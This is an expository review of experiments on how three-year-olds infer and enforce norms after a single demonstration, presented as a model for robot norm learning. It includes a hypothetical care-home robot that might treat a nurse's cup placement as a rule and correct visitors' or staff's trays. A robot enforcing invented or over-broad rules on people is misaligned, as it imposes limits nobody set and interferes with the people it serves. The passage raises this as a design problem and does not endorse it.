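# Children's learning of norms from single demonstrations as a model for robot norm learning

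## Norms, demonstrations and the limits of a single example

A norm is a group's shared standard for what people ought or ought not to do. Groups write down few of their norms, so newcomers learn them mostly by watching what others do and what they object to. Developmental psychologists have found that three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm from a single demonstration, that is, from watching one person do something once. This ability matters to roboticists because a robot in a home or a hospital will encounter local expectations that no programmer thought to list.

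*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) gives an example of this ability. An adult put a small building block on a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, then pushed the block along with a suction cup until it fell into the gutter. The child had a turn with the objects, and then a hand puppet called Max, who had been "asleep" during the demonstration, put the block on the board and lifted the board so that the block slid into the gutter. Children often objected, even though nobody had told them that there was a right way to do it. How often they objected depended on how the adult had behaved. Their objections in this and similar tasks included "It does not go like this!" and "You must use this!"

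The children were treating the suction cup as the correct way to get the block into the gutter. They were not pointing out a failure, since Max did get the block there.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

Schmidt and Rakoczy, in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, distinguish expectations about how people will behave from expectations about how they should behave. Suppose everyone on a hospital ward happens to drink tea. If a nurse orders coffee, the sensible response is to revise the prediction that staff will drink tea, since it rested only on a regularity. But if staff must wash their hands before touching a patient and a nurse doesn't, the nurse is at fault and the rule needs no revision. Schmidt and Rakoczy also separate norms from force. Gravity makes people fall and a gun to the head makes them comply, but people can break a norm, and it still applies to them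 when they do.

Norms of this kind are agent-neutral, meaning they apply to everyone in the relevant situation, not only the learner. In *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt contrast the thought "I do what she just did" with the thought "This is how one does it". A child who had only the first thought could still copy the adult faithfully. To object to Max, she needs the second, because Max never saw the demonstration and never agreed to anything.

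The suction-cup rule, if there is one, is a conventional norm, meaning one that could have been different, like game rules and table manners. Moral norms, such as the norm against hurting people for no reason, rest on welfare, fairness and rights, and most writers on the subject do not regard them as arbitrary. A learner who has never heard of a rule against hitting can still see that hitting hurts, but has to learn conventional norms from other people, because no amount of thinking about blocks and boards will reveal that the suction cup is obligatory. Not every convention is a norm, however. Rakoczy and Schmidt mention clothing as an area where a community can share an arbitrary habit without anyone being at fault for departing from it.

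Norms also have a scope, meaning the people, objects, places and times to which they apply. Picking up the ball is a foul for most players in soccer but is allowed in handball. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, note that people typically take moral norms to cover virtually everyone, and conventional norms to cover only those who have openly or tacitly agreed to them. Researchers dispute how fundamental this distinction is. A learner therefore has to work out a norm's scope as well as the norm itself.

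### What one act leaves open

The adult may have used the suction cup because he was following the rules of a game, because he liked suction cups, out of habit, or on a whim. The child would have seen the same movement in each case. Jensen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a person who carries a traveler's suitcase off a train, perhaps to help, to impress the traveler, or to steal the suitcase.

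A single observed action could be subject to a norm, or it could just as well be a quirk of the person performing it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits several hypotheses. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it as an epistemological problem for the young learner, who needs some basis for treating the action as subject to a norm.

Watching more people would help a learner tell a norm from a personal desire. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray across the room to a return station. The diner may like returning trays, or there may be a norm. Tan and Ong treat a desire as belonging to one person and a norm as constraining everybody in the setting, so seeing a bystander scold another diner for leaving without returning a tray is especially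 informative. If the visitor sees only one diner return a tray and there is no bystander, both explanations become more likely. Tan and Ong gave American adults a version of the story. When participants supposed that the diner had returned the tray, they gave higher estimates both that the diner wanted to return it and that a norm existed.

Even if the child at the board somehow knows there is a rule, the demonstration fits "use the suction cup", "keep the board flat" and "don't push the block with your fingers". Lifting the board would break the first two rules but not the third. The demonstration also doesn't show how widely the rule applies. It might hold for this board or for every board with a gutter, for the adult's own family or for everyone, during this game or whenever the objects are on the table.

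The adult's push is at best evidence that pushing is allowed. To reach the much stronger conclusion that pushing is required and lifting forbidden, a learner needs a default assumption about acts that nobody demonstrated. *Unspoken Rules*, a paper in the journal *Cognitive Science*, sets out two such defaults. A learner can assume that whatever nobody has expressly forbidden is permitted, in which case Max may lift the board, or that whatever nobody has expressly permitted is forbidden, in which case he may not. The demonstration does not favor either default, so the learner has to supply one. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) examines how adults and children fill this gap, and extends the question from permissions and prohibitions to obligations.

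A learner who fills these gaps too freely can infer a false norm, one that does not exist in the group. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds inferred norms, and enforced them on others, even when an adult had given no verbal or behavioral sign of one. A simulated agent made the same mistake in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). It inferred norms by watching other agents, and in most cases its precision was low, meaning that many of the norms it inferred were not ones the others practiced.

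Learning an over-broad norm is a different error, in which the learner applies a real norm beyond its scope. For example, a child who knows soccer makes this error by telling a handball player to put the ball down.

It helps to distinguish mistakes about whether a rule exists from mistakes about how widely it applies, because different evidence corrects them. If another player lifts the board in the same game and nobody watching minds, that is evidence that there is no rule. If someone lifts a different board in another room, that is evidence only against the rule applying that widely, so the learner should narrow it rather than drop it. A learner can also be reasonable but wrong. The experimenters invented the suction-cup game, so strictly speaking no group had a rule about it, but an adult who handles unfamiliar objects confidently gives some reason to suspect one.

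### Copying an act and inferring its goal

Robots learn from demonstrations in two main ways. In imitation learning, the robot learns to reproduce the act. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that learns a new manipulation task from a single video of a person doing it. The system estimates how far the robot has progressed through the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should show next, and derives movements from that prediction. The robot takes 29 seconds on average to learn a skill, and its average success rate on new tasks is 62%. Human evaluators scored each attempt against completion criteria for the task. They did not assess whether the person in the video had to do it that way, or whether anyone else should. Such a robot could perhaps learn to push the block with a suction cup, but it would have no grounds for objecting to Max.

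Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose of a demonstrated act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores what the machine does in each situation, and the machine looks for behavior that maximizes the total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from observed behavior to a reward that would make that behavior the best choice. A robot that recovers the reward can pursue the same goal by other means, which is useful when its arm or its table differs from the demonstrator's.

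The trouble is that many rewards fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates an exact result for a common variant of the problem, in which the agent also earns something for keeping its choices varied. The rewards that explain a given pattern of behavior are all those of the form

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Here π_t(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s at time t, γ is a discount on the future, and E is the average over the situations s′ that might come next. The remaining term, ν, can be any function of time and situation that is zero at the end. Each choice of ν gives a different reward, but all of these rewards make the same behavior optimal. The result also assumes that the observer fully knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than a single demonstration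 shows.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning also assumes the human is approximately optimal, which is a poor description of someone who is still learning. A robot that makes this assumption would treat a trainee's mistake or a veteran's unthinking habit as something the person wanted.

Fixing both problems would still not teach the robot the norm. Even if the robot knew for certain that the adult finds it rewarding to use the suction cup, it would only have learned a fact about him, whether he enjoys using it or dreads a scolding if he does anything else. The claim that Max ought to use the suction cup is about Max and everyone else who plays, so it needs evidence, or assumptions, about the group.

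### Why prior assumptions carry so much weight

A learner who settles on one explanation after a single demonstration has relied on something besides the demonstration. Statisticians call this a prior, which is the probability a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) combine priors with data using Bayes' rule, so that a robot can keep several plausible models of its surroundings without having to commit to one.

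A learner's prior beliefs matter less as evidence accumulates. If thirty people push the block with the suction cup and nobody lifts the board, it is hard to believe that they all had the same whim, whatever the learner thought beforehand. A single example does much less to change those beliefs. If a learner starts out thinking a habit is nine times as likely as a rule, and the adult's push is equally likely under both, the learner should still favor a habit nine to one after seeing it. A learner who started with the opposite odds would remain just as confident of a rule. Only a detail that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as the adult seeming to know what the objects are for, can shift the odds. The push also can't help the learner decide whether a rule covers this board or all boards, because it is equally likely in either case.

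A robot that learns from one example has prior assumptions whether or not its designers wrote any down. Chen and colleagues' system had trained on 193,462 robot trajectories from 229 tasks, along with 5,847 videos of people, before it saw any new task. What it learns from a new video depends heavily on what that training taught it about how tasks unfold. It would need another source for any assumption about which acts set rules for other people.

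### The cup on the tray

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a new staff member's first day at a care home. The newcomer has to learn where to walk without disrupting residents, when and how someone can change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. A care robot in the same building may face the same task. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behavior into permissible and impermissible, which the community backs with observable sanctions (responses that penalize a violation) rather than physical barriers. The robot is therefore physically able to do many things in the common room that the norms forbid.

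In a smaller example from such a home, a robot that helps with meals sees a nurse put a cup on the left side of a resident's tray. It sees this once, and nobody comments. The nurse may be left-handed, or the plate may have taken up the right side. The resident may have a weak right arm and be unable to reach a cup anywhere else, in which case the placement matters a great deal for her welfare, but not for that of the man at the next table. The home may have a convention that cups go on the left so that staff can see at a glance who has been drinking. Or the nurse may have put the cup down without thinking about where.

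A robot that imitates will put the next cup on the left, which in most of these cases does no harm. A robot that infers rewards will conclude that the nurse values having cups on the left, or something that this placement brings about. The difficulty starts when the robot treats the placement as a norm, because it then has a reason to move the cup that a visiting daughter has set on the right, or to tell a new orderly that he has made a mistake. If the home has no such rule, the robot is enforcing a false norm. If the rule applies only to the resident with the weak arm, a robot that rearranges every tray in the dining room is enforcing an overly broad one. Yet a robot that never infers a norm from one example may put that resident's next cup on the right, where she cannot reach it.

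What should the robot assume about cups, trays and care homes before it has watched anyone serve a meal? How sure of a rule should it be before it corrects someone else's tray?

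## How experiments detect that a child has inferred a rule

Psychologists need a way to tell that a child has inferred a rule before children can serve as a model for the care robot. Two- and three-year-olds are too young to be interviewed about rules, so researchers must judge from what the children do.

Copying is weak evidence that a child has inferred a rule, because a child can copy an act faithfully without thinking that any other way would be wrong. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, give the example of a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward. The move is legal in chess, but the toddler may just like pushing pawns.

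A child who expects other people to act the same way has generalized from the demonstration, but she may only be predicting what they will do, not judging what they should do. Studies that measure how long infants look at an event have the same problem, because infants can look longer either from surprise at an unusual act or from disapproval of a wrong one.

An objection is better evidence that a child has inferred a rule, because a failed prediction gives her no reason to correct anyone. If she tells the puppet, Max, to do it differently, she is holding him to a rule even though his action doesn't affect her. Schmidt and Rakoczy regard such objections as the clearest sign that a child understands that a norm is binding. But a child may also correct a puppet just because she prefers the other action, so a single objection is weak evidence without a comparison.

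### Staging a mistake

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) designed the protest method, described in *The Sources of Normativity*, to supply that comparison. The rule-breaker is Max, a hand puppet operated by a second experimenter. Rakoczy (2022) explains the choice of a puppet in *Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind*. The rule-breaker has to make the same mistake on cue for every child, and can't be an adult because children might treat an adult as an authority. Ethical limits usually prevent researchers from training other children for the part, and Rakoczy adds that sufficiently sensitive robots do not yet exist.

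A session begins with a warm-up in which the puppet, Max, makes practical blunders, such as forgetting a tool he needs. The child gets used to him and learns that she may step in. Later researchers kept this stage. In *How to Dax?* (Paulus, 2017), a puppet tried to draw with a broken pencil. If the child stayed silent, the experimenter asked whether the puppet was doing it correctly and then invited the child to help. In *Is the majority always right?*, Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan (2023) had puppets force puzzle pieces into the wrong slots so that children would see them as clumsy rather than as superior, adult-like agents.

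Max then leaves, and in the model phase an adult shows the child what to do with some new objects. One of the 2008 games, "daxing", used a board and block like those in the suction-cup game, but replaced the suction cup with two pieces of wood that fit together to make a bat. The adult pushed the block into the gutter with the bat, and also lifted the board so that the block slid in. For some children, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the lifting as a slip. For others, the adult presented both actions as things one could do with the objects and named neither.

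After the child has a turn, Max comes back for the test phase. He says either that he is going to dax or that he is going to show the child something. In both cases he lifts the board twice, for about 15 seconds each time. Lifting the board is a mistake only if pushing is how one daxes and Max has said he is daxing.

Researchers code video of the child's reactions before, during and after each of Max's two attempts, and give the whole game the strongest kind of protest that appears. Normative protest uses the vocabulary of rules, as in "No! It does not go like this!" Imperative protest is an order without that vocabulary, such as "Take the stick!" Such an order might express only a liking for sticks, so Rakoczy and colleagues treat it as indirect evidence, and only where children give more such orders when the act is a mistake than when it isn't. A second observer coded a fifth of the sessions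 and agreed closely with the first (a weighted kappa of .88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The daxing experiments

In Study 1, Rakoczy and colleagues tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. Each child played two games in which Max's act was a mistake and two in which it wasn't. The three-year-olds used rule language significantly more often when Max had made a mistake. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, put their average at between 0.8 and 1 out of two games, so they protested normatively a little under half the time. The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in normative protest. When the researchers counted orders as well, protest was more common after mistakes, and the effect did not differ reliably between the age groups.

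Study 1 did not require children to judge whether a rule applied, because they had never learned one in the cases where Max's act was not a mistake. In Study 2A, another 24 three-year-olds learned a rule in every game. The adult and child first built with some blocks. Then the adult announced a game called daxing and brought out a wall with holes in it. One block, half red and half blue, served as a die, and a player could put a block into its hole only when the die came up blue. After they had played for a while, Max arrived and built with the blocks. Half the time he had said that he would dax too, and half the time that he would build instead.

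The children protested far more when Max had said he was joining in, although only the announcement differed between conditions. The difference held when only normative protest was counted, and it was larger than in Study 1. Condition explained about 49% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial eta squared), compared with 32% for three-year-olds in Study 1. The children had evidently concluded that building was wrong only for someone who was daxing. In Study 2B, 24 two-year-olds played simpler versions. They also protested more when Max claimed to be playing, but they almost never used rule language.

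In these experiments, the adult named each game, taught it, and let the child play before Max appeared, so no child learned a rule from a single demonstration. In Study 1 the adult also performed the forbidden act and marked it as a mistake, so the child did not need a default assumption about acts that nobody had demonstrated. The experiments show that three-year-olds can hold someone else to a rule they have learned. To find out whether they will infer the rule themselves, researchers had to remove the teaching, as Schmidt and colleagues later did with the suction cup.

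### Other reasons to object

Because Max, the puppet, does the same thing in both conditions, a dislike of lifted boards can't explain why children object more in one of them. Brandl and colleagues argue that the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. The child may be reacting to Max saying one thing and doing another, failing to manage the right action, or disobeying an adult.

The mismatch between what Max says and what he does is a problem because it occurs only when he makes a mistake, saying he will dax and then not doing it. Study 2A doesn't resolve this problem because the announcement itself changes.

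Brandl and colleagues tested the idea with a story that they acted out for 37 children between three and five. A toy father explained the traffic lights to his toy children, and one of them announced that it would cross the road. When it crossed on red, only five of the 37 children commented, and only one of them used rule language. When the light was green and the figure walked across the yard instead of the road, 15 commented, six of them in rule language ("Wrong! You have to cross the street!"). Nearly all the children had answered questions about the traffic-light rule correctly, so ignorance does not explain their silence at the red light. The story format does not explain it either, because 15 of 32 children protested normatively when Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing mistake with miniature figures.

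So a mismatch alone can prompt rule language, but it may not explain all such protest. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that children may think people ought to do what they have said they will do. They also classify the suction-cup experiment as having no mismatch, along with a 2009 study by Rakoczy and others in which a nonverbal cue showed whether the rule applied.

A child who protests "It does not go like this!" may be trying to help a puppet that does not know how to do the action or cannot do it, rather than enforcing a rule. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Tuncgenc, Hohenberger and Rakoczy with Turkish two- and three-year-olds, in which a puppet tried to assemble the bat but could not, for instance because its hands were bound together. After two failed attempts, it lifted the board and said, "I daxed!" Children helped this puppet more than one that was unwilling to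 assemble the bat, but they used no less rule language.

So children also show normative protest against violations that aren't willful. It is less clear whether this counts against the method. A player who can't pick up the right piece and moves another one has still made a wrong move, and the puppet in this experiment had also falsely claimed to have daxed. Brandl and colleagues would like to know whether the protests started before or after that claim.

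The authority explanation is harder to dismiss. An adult introduces the game and then ignores Max's mistake, so the child may be stepping in on the adult's behalf. When Brandl and colleagues ran the daxing task, they saw many children look to the experimenter and intervene only when they got no response. But in Study 2A the same adult had taught the same game in both conditions, and children mostly let Max build once he had said he wasn't playing. If they were enforcing an adult's order about how to dax, they understood it as applying to anyone who played the game and to nobody else, which makes it very close to a rule.

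Brandl and colleagues reviewed eleven studies that used the method and judged only two free of all three problems. One concerned property, and in the other a puppet tore up someone else's drawing. Neither involved an arbitrary convention, so the authority explanation remains possible for the norms that matter most here.

### Are the rules of a game norms?

Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, doubts that daxing involves a norm. The experiments use what the philosopher John Searle calls constitutive rules, which create an activity by defining what counts as doing it. Kicking the ball into the goal counts as scoring in football, but this rule does not oblige anyone to score.

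Brinck compares two bad schoolteachers. One has a forged diploma, and the other is qualified but turns up late and plays computer games during working hours. Only the second has violated the norms for teachers, because the first was never really a teacher. On Brinck's view, Max is like the forger, because he isn't daxing at all when he lifts the board, and he needs an explanation rather than blame. To violate a norm of the game, he would have to push the block correctly while, say, trying to frighten the other players. The children's own words partly fit this reading, as in one of Brinck's examples, "I'll show you, this is how you dax!"

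Brinck is probably right that the children are correcting Max and not punishing him. But besides telling him that his activity has another name, they tell him what he must do, and Brandl and colleagues report that some physically stop him from lifting the board. That would be odd behavior from a child who had learned only a definition. Brandl and colleagues also hold that a rule which creates a game can regulate how people play it, and Max has said that he is playing. Part of the dispute is over the word "norm", since anyone who counts the rules of chess as norms can accept most of Brinck's account of what Max got wrong. Brinck's objection is also weaker against the suction-cup experiment, where the adult named no game and so gave Max no definition to meet. *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules* (Brinck, 2015) suggests ways to answer the criticism while keeping the experimental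 method.

Brinck describes a study of after-school care in which children as old as nine changed the rules of games such as Monopoly to suit the players when they were among themselves. When an adult played, they tended to ask the adult for the rules and follow them. A laboratory session may therefore make children look stricter about rules than they are, because the adult who has just taught them the game is sitting nearby.

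### Warm-ups, shy children and puppets

The warm-up gives children practice in correcting Max, and Brandl and colleagues suspect it may also convince them that he can't do things properly. Every child had the same warm-up before both kinds of game, so it can't by itself produce a difference between the games. But it probably raises the total number of objections, so the rates are a poor guide to how often three-year-olds correct people in a kindergarten.

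Children also differ in how willing they are to speak up. In Study 1, those who intervened more in the warm-up protested more at the later mistakes, with a correlation of .46, or .32 after controlling for age. This can't explain the main result either, because the researchers compared each child with herself. It matters more for the children who said nothing, since Rakoczy and colleagues suggested that some of them had noticed the mistake but were too shy to mention it. Rakoczy later acknowledged that the two-year-olds might just have been less comfortable with the puppet. Paulus compared protest with teachers' ratings of shyness in 82 kindergarten children and found no link. A modest link is still possible, because the estimate was imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for normative protest ran from −.34 to .09).

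Children know that the puppet, Max, is a toy, so they may only be pretending to correct him. Rakoczy replies that pretending draws on ordinary concepts, just as someone counting cartoon carrots uses the same numbers as someone counting real ones. *Simulating peers* (Stengelin, Haun and Kanngiesser, 2023) compared how 144 German children between three and a half and four and a half treated puppets, other children and adults. The children thought of puppets as having less of a mind, but their responses to norms varied little across the three. According to Hardecker and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in protest rates. This makes it unlikely that children protest only against puppets, though it does not prove that the rates are equal.

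*Children over-imitate adults and peers more than puppets* (Stengelin, Ball and colleagues, 2023) found that children copied puppets slightly less often than they copied people. This matters more for studies in which a puppet demonstrates an act than for those in which a puppet gets one wrong.

Older children also correct real peers. In a study led by Patricia Kanngiesser (reported in Medical Xpress, 2021), researchers taught some children to sort blocks by color and others to sort them by shape, then had one child watch another play. Observers intervened more often when the other child seemed to be using the wrong rule. The study included 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, according to the abstract reproduced in Bownds (2022). Rural children relied more on imperative protest than urban children did. A researcher who counts only protests that mention a rule could therefore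 underestimate how many children in some places have understood it.

### How much to conclude from a protest

If children object to an act in one setting but not in another, they most likely consider it incorrect in the first setting, for other people as well as themselves. Brandl and colleagues agree that an understanding of norms is often the best explanation for such protest, but they consider protest confirming rather than conclusive evidence and want researchers to look for other signs. For example, if an adult promises candy for a correct daxing move and then withholds it, a child who understands the rule might repeat the move to show that she has earned the candy.

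Researchers can infer little from a protest about what the child thinks the rule is based on. She may not know whether a whole group shares it, or whether its members expect each other to follow it, which some philosophers consider essential to a social norm. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that she doesn't realize daxing could have been done differently. Early protest also doesn't show that children are born with a special faculty for norms. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts that three-year-olds protest in this way but argues that children build the relevant thinking skills through social interaction.

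Silence is even harder to interpret, as the children at the toy traffic light showed. Schmidt and Rakoczy say this is true of the method in general, because a child who does not intervene may be shy, may not care, or may not have understood.

### Replications

Brandl and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of games, pretend play, tools, property and other topics, and in all of them children protested more when someone violated a norm. However, Rakoczy was an author of nine of the studies, and most varied the task or the question instead of repeating the 2008 experiment.

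Paulus, working independently, reused daxing and a second game from 2008, but only in the version where the puppet makes a mistake. Brandl and colleagues did the same with their miniature figures. Neither study is a direct replication, because without the other condition neither could check that children protest less when the same act is not a mistake. None of this work is a multi-laboratory replication, in which several teams follow one protocol to measure an effect more precisely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The three-year-olds in Study 1 protested normatively in 40 to 50% of the games where Max made a mistake, but there were only 24 of them. Paulus's children, who were five years old on average, did so in about 31%.

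## Which features of a single act make children treat it as a rule

An adult who teaches a child a game gives several hints at once that there is a right way to play it. He may use the language of rules, look at the child and say her name, and act as if he is following a familiar routine. Nearly all experiments on the subject before 2011 combined these hints, so nobody knew which of them led children to infer a rule. Schmidt and colleagues designed the suction-cup experiment to separate them. It used no rule language and varied whether the adult addressed the child and whether he seemed to know what the objects were for.

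### Recognizing an act and inventing one

The experiment involved 64 three-year-olds from urban daycare centers, all within about two months of their third birthday, in four groups of 16. Each child did four tasks with unfamiliar objects: the board and suction cup, a catapult built from a cardboard tube and half a tennis ball, a plastic case for tipping out two toy frogs, and a bucket with a wheel and a rubber brick.

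For half of the children, the adult behaved as if he recognized the objects. The box stood next to him as though it belonged to him, and he raised his index finger and hummed with a rising tone as he worked. For the other half, he behaved as if he were inventing something. The box turned up unexpectedly, and he wondered aloud what was in it, held a finger to his chin, and shrugged after each step. In both conditions, he made the same movements with the objects and handled them without difficulty.

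The adult also either addressed the child or ignored her. When he addressed her, he sat at her table, said her name before he began, and made eye contact three times during the demonstration. Psychologists call these ostensive cues, meaning signals that show a learner a demonstration is for her. When he ignored her, he was a stranger at a separate table who had been writing and never looked at anyone. He drew attention only by talking to himself and making noise as he unpacked the box. This was enough to get children to watch, since they watched 99% of the steps in the sessions the researchers checked.

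The child was then given the objects and told, "Now, you can have that." The researchers avoided saying "It's your turn" because it might have suggested a game. Finally, Max, the puppet, came back and did something different with the objects for about 20 seconds.

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had recognized the objects, and in 1.13 when he had invented the act. These figures count orders, pointing at the missing suction cup and handing it to Max as protest, so they don't measure how often children used rule language. Whether the adult had recognized the objects or invented the act explained about 21% of the variation in protest that other factors did not explain. Whether he had addressed the child explained none. When he recognized the objects, 15 of the 16 children he addressed and 14 of the 16 he ignored protested at least once. When he invented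 the act, nine of those he addressed and eight of those he ignored did.

Three-year-olds will hold someone else to an act without rule words, a name for the game or a lesson. Unlike the inventor, the adult who recognized the objects owned the box, had a plan and was confident, so it is harder to say what about him the children responded to. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that planning alone was responsible, since children watch adults carry out plans all day and can't take every one for a norm. They think the children noticed that he had done this before. But his familiarity could have come from his culture or just from personal habit, and they acknowledge that their experiment does not show which the children had in mind.

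This limits how much the cue could help a robot. Nearly everyone who works in a care home handles cups and trays confidently, whether they are following a rule or a habit, so almost everything the robot saw would include the behavior that more than doubled protest in the laboratory.

### Protest after an invented act

Even when the adult had shrugged as he performed the act, children objected to Max's alternative in roughly a quarter of the tasks. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that Max's mistakes in the warm-up may have led the children to watch for more, or that children may assume by default that adults' acts follow norms. The second explanation would make children what Schmidt and colleagues call "promiscuous normativists". The phrase is modeled on "promiscuous teleology", the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's term for young children's readiness to see a purpose in all kinds of things, including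 natural objects.

This protest is only background noise if the warm-up caused it. But if children assume by default that there is a norm, it is the experiment's most interesting result, because it shows the assumption surviving an adult's display of ignorance. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every condition gave children some reason to infer a norm.

The study also had no neutral condition, in which the adult seemed neither knowledgeable nor puzzled. The difference between 2.47 and 1.13 could mean that children infer a rule when the adult seems to recognize the objects and otherwise wouldn't. It could equally mean that they infer rules anyway, but hold back when the adult seems puzzled. The adult who invented an act also may not have looked as clueless as the researchers intended. He examined the objects, settled on something to do with them, and finished, as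 in every condition, with a laugh and a flourish of both hands. Some children may have concluded that he had just discovered how the objects worked.

### Children who did not copy the act

Children also copied the adult more faithfully when he recognized the objects, reproducing all his steps in the right order in 2.56 tasks, compared with 1.75 when he invented the act. Copying might therefore explain the protests, since a child who has just pushed the block with the suction cup may object when Max does something else because it isn't what she did.

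Schmidt and colleagues compared tasks in which children had copied the adult to the same extent. Where children had copied fully, they protested 70% of the time if the adult had appeared to recognize the activity and 42% if the adult had appeared to invent it. Where they had copied only some of the steps, they protested 48% and 16% of the time. The adult's manner therefore mattered even when children had copied equally.

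Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children interpreted the act as normative whether or not they had imitated it. Their comparison supports this when children copied the act fully or partly, but gives it little support when they copied nothing. Eleven children copied nothing in a total of 20 tasks, and they objected to Max in only one of those tasks.

The children who didn't copy the act may have stayed silent for the same reason, such as shyness. Or doing the act may be part of how a child comes to see it as the way it is done. Twenty tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the children chose for themselves whether to copy. An experiment in which some children get no turn before Max arrives would be more informative. So far, the finding is that children enforce a rule after seeing one demonstration and, usually, at least partly attempting the act themselves. The experiment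 did not clearly show that children infer norms from watching alone, as a robot might be designed to do.

### Junk from a trash bag

The objects themselves may also have suggested a rule. A board with a gutter looks made for a purpose, so a child may suspect that there is a proper way to use it. Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello removed this hint in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016).

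In one experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, a three-year-old happened to be watching while an adult she didn't know took some junk out of a trash bag and did something brief and pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. In another condition, the adult first said "Look!" In a third, the adult made the act look accidental. A puppet then handled the junk in a slightly different way to reach a similar result.

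Children protested against the puppet whether the adult had said "Look!" or the children had merely happened to see the act. There is no rule about snail shells and bits of wood, and neither the objects nor the adult suggested one. If children were inferring a norm here, it was a false one, and they were prepared to impose it on someone else. This is the main evidence for promiscuous normativity, the tendency to infer norms from acts that no norm governs. Schmidt and Rakoczy relate it to the philosopher David Hume's warning against moving from "is" to "ought", which these children seem to do.

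The junk experiment also helps fill a gap in the suction-cup study, which had no neutral condition. The adult who emptied the trash bag showed no special familiarity with its contents, but children still objected to the puppet, so the adult's recognition of the objects can't be necessary. It seems more likely that children expect a norm from the start, and that the puzzled adult in the earlier experiment gave them a reason to doubt it. In their later review, Schmidt and Rakoczy similarly write that children almost seem to assume that social actions are norm-governed unless something indicates otherwise.

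### Why the accident condition matters most

According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children in the junk experiments inferred a norm in every condition except the one where the act was an accident. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, say more cautiously that children protested more after an intentional act than after an unintentional one. On either account, the accident condition is the strongest evidence that the protests had something to do with norms.

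Children protested less when the adult's act was an accident, so they must have been responding to the fact that the adult meant to do it. Without the accident condition, the protests could have simpler explanations. The children might have been alert for mistakes after the warm-up, disliked what the puppet did, or objected to anything they had not just seen. Each of these would lead to just as much protest after an accident, because the child has seen the same sort of thing happen to the same junk.

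The condition also shows that three-year-olds, though quick to infer rules, don't turn every movement they see into one. A learner who did would be useless. In 2011, Schmidt and colleagues had called for tests with clearly accidental acts to find out when young children make no normative interpretation at all.

Research on tools also suggests that intention matters. DiYanni and Kelemen (2008) describe an experiment by Phillips, Kelemen, Seston and Casler in which three-year-olds saw someone operate a light box with one of two equally effective tools. After a brief intentional use, the children kept going back to that tool and treated it as being only for the box, but they did not do so after an accidental use. The experiment measured which tool the children chose rather than whether they corrected anyone, so it provides little evidence about norms.

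However, infants under two already copy intentional acts more often than accidental ones, as Li and colleagues note. If the older children in the junk experiments also didn't copy the accident, their silence could partly have the same cause as that of the non-copiers in the suction-cup study. They would then have disregarded the accident before considering whether it showed a norm.

Heyes's more fundamental objection is that the child has no evidence that the act is even common, let alone required, because she sees it once, done by one person in one setting, and nobody approves of it. If the child is nevertheless stating a rule, Heyes writes, her normativity is "perverted" rather than promiscuous. Heyes thinks it more likely that the child finds it unpleasant when her prediction fails and expects to miss out on approval or a warm feeling. By this age, children have learned that words like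 "no" and "must" get other people to change what they are doing, so they use them on the puppet.

The accident condition does not refute this account. People tend to repeat what they do on purpose and not what they do by mistake, so a child who only makes predictions would also be less surprised by the puppet after an accident. The suction-cup results are harder for Heyes to explain, because the adult's movements were identical in both conditions and the difference in protest persisted among children who had copied them fully. Heyes would have to say that a confident manner creates a stronger expectation than a puzzled one, which is possible. Heyes proposes testing whether a child still objects to only one of the puppet's acts when the correct and incorrect acts are equally familiar to her. The suction-cup experiment did not control for familiarity in this way, because Max's act was always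 the new one.

### Who performs the act

Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment by Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010) that comes close to the test Heyes wants. Three- and four-year-olds watched an adult and another child do different things with the same objects, and they preferred to copy the adult. When a puppet later did what the other child had done, they criticized it, but they let it do what the adult had done. They had seen both acts, so novelty alone can't explain their criticism. However, they had mostly practiced the adult's version themselves, so the two acts were still not equally familiar.

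Adults may have this advantage because children take them to know more. Schmidt and Rakoczy also describe a 2009 experiment in which four-year-olds met one person who had named objects correctly and another who had proved unreliable. The children learned games selectively from the reliable person and protested when a third party broke the rules that person had shown them. Children may treat age, past accuracy and assured handling of an object all as signs that a person knows how things are done.

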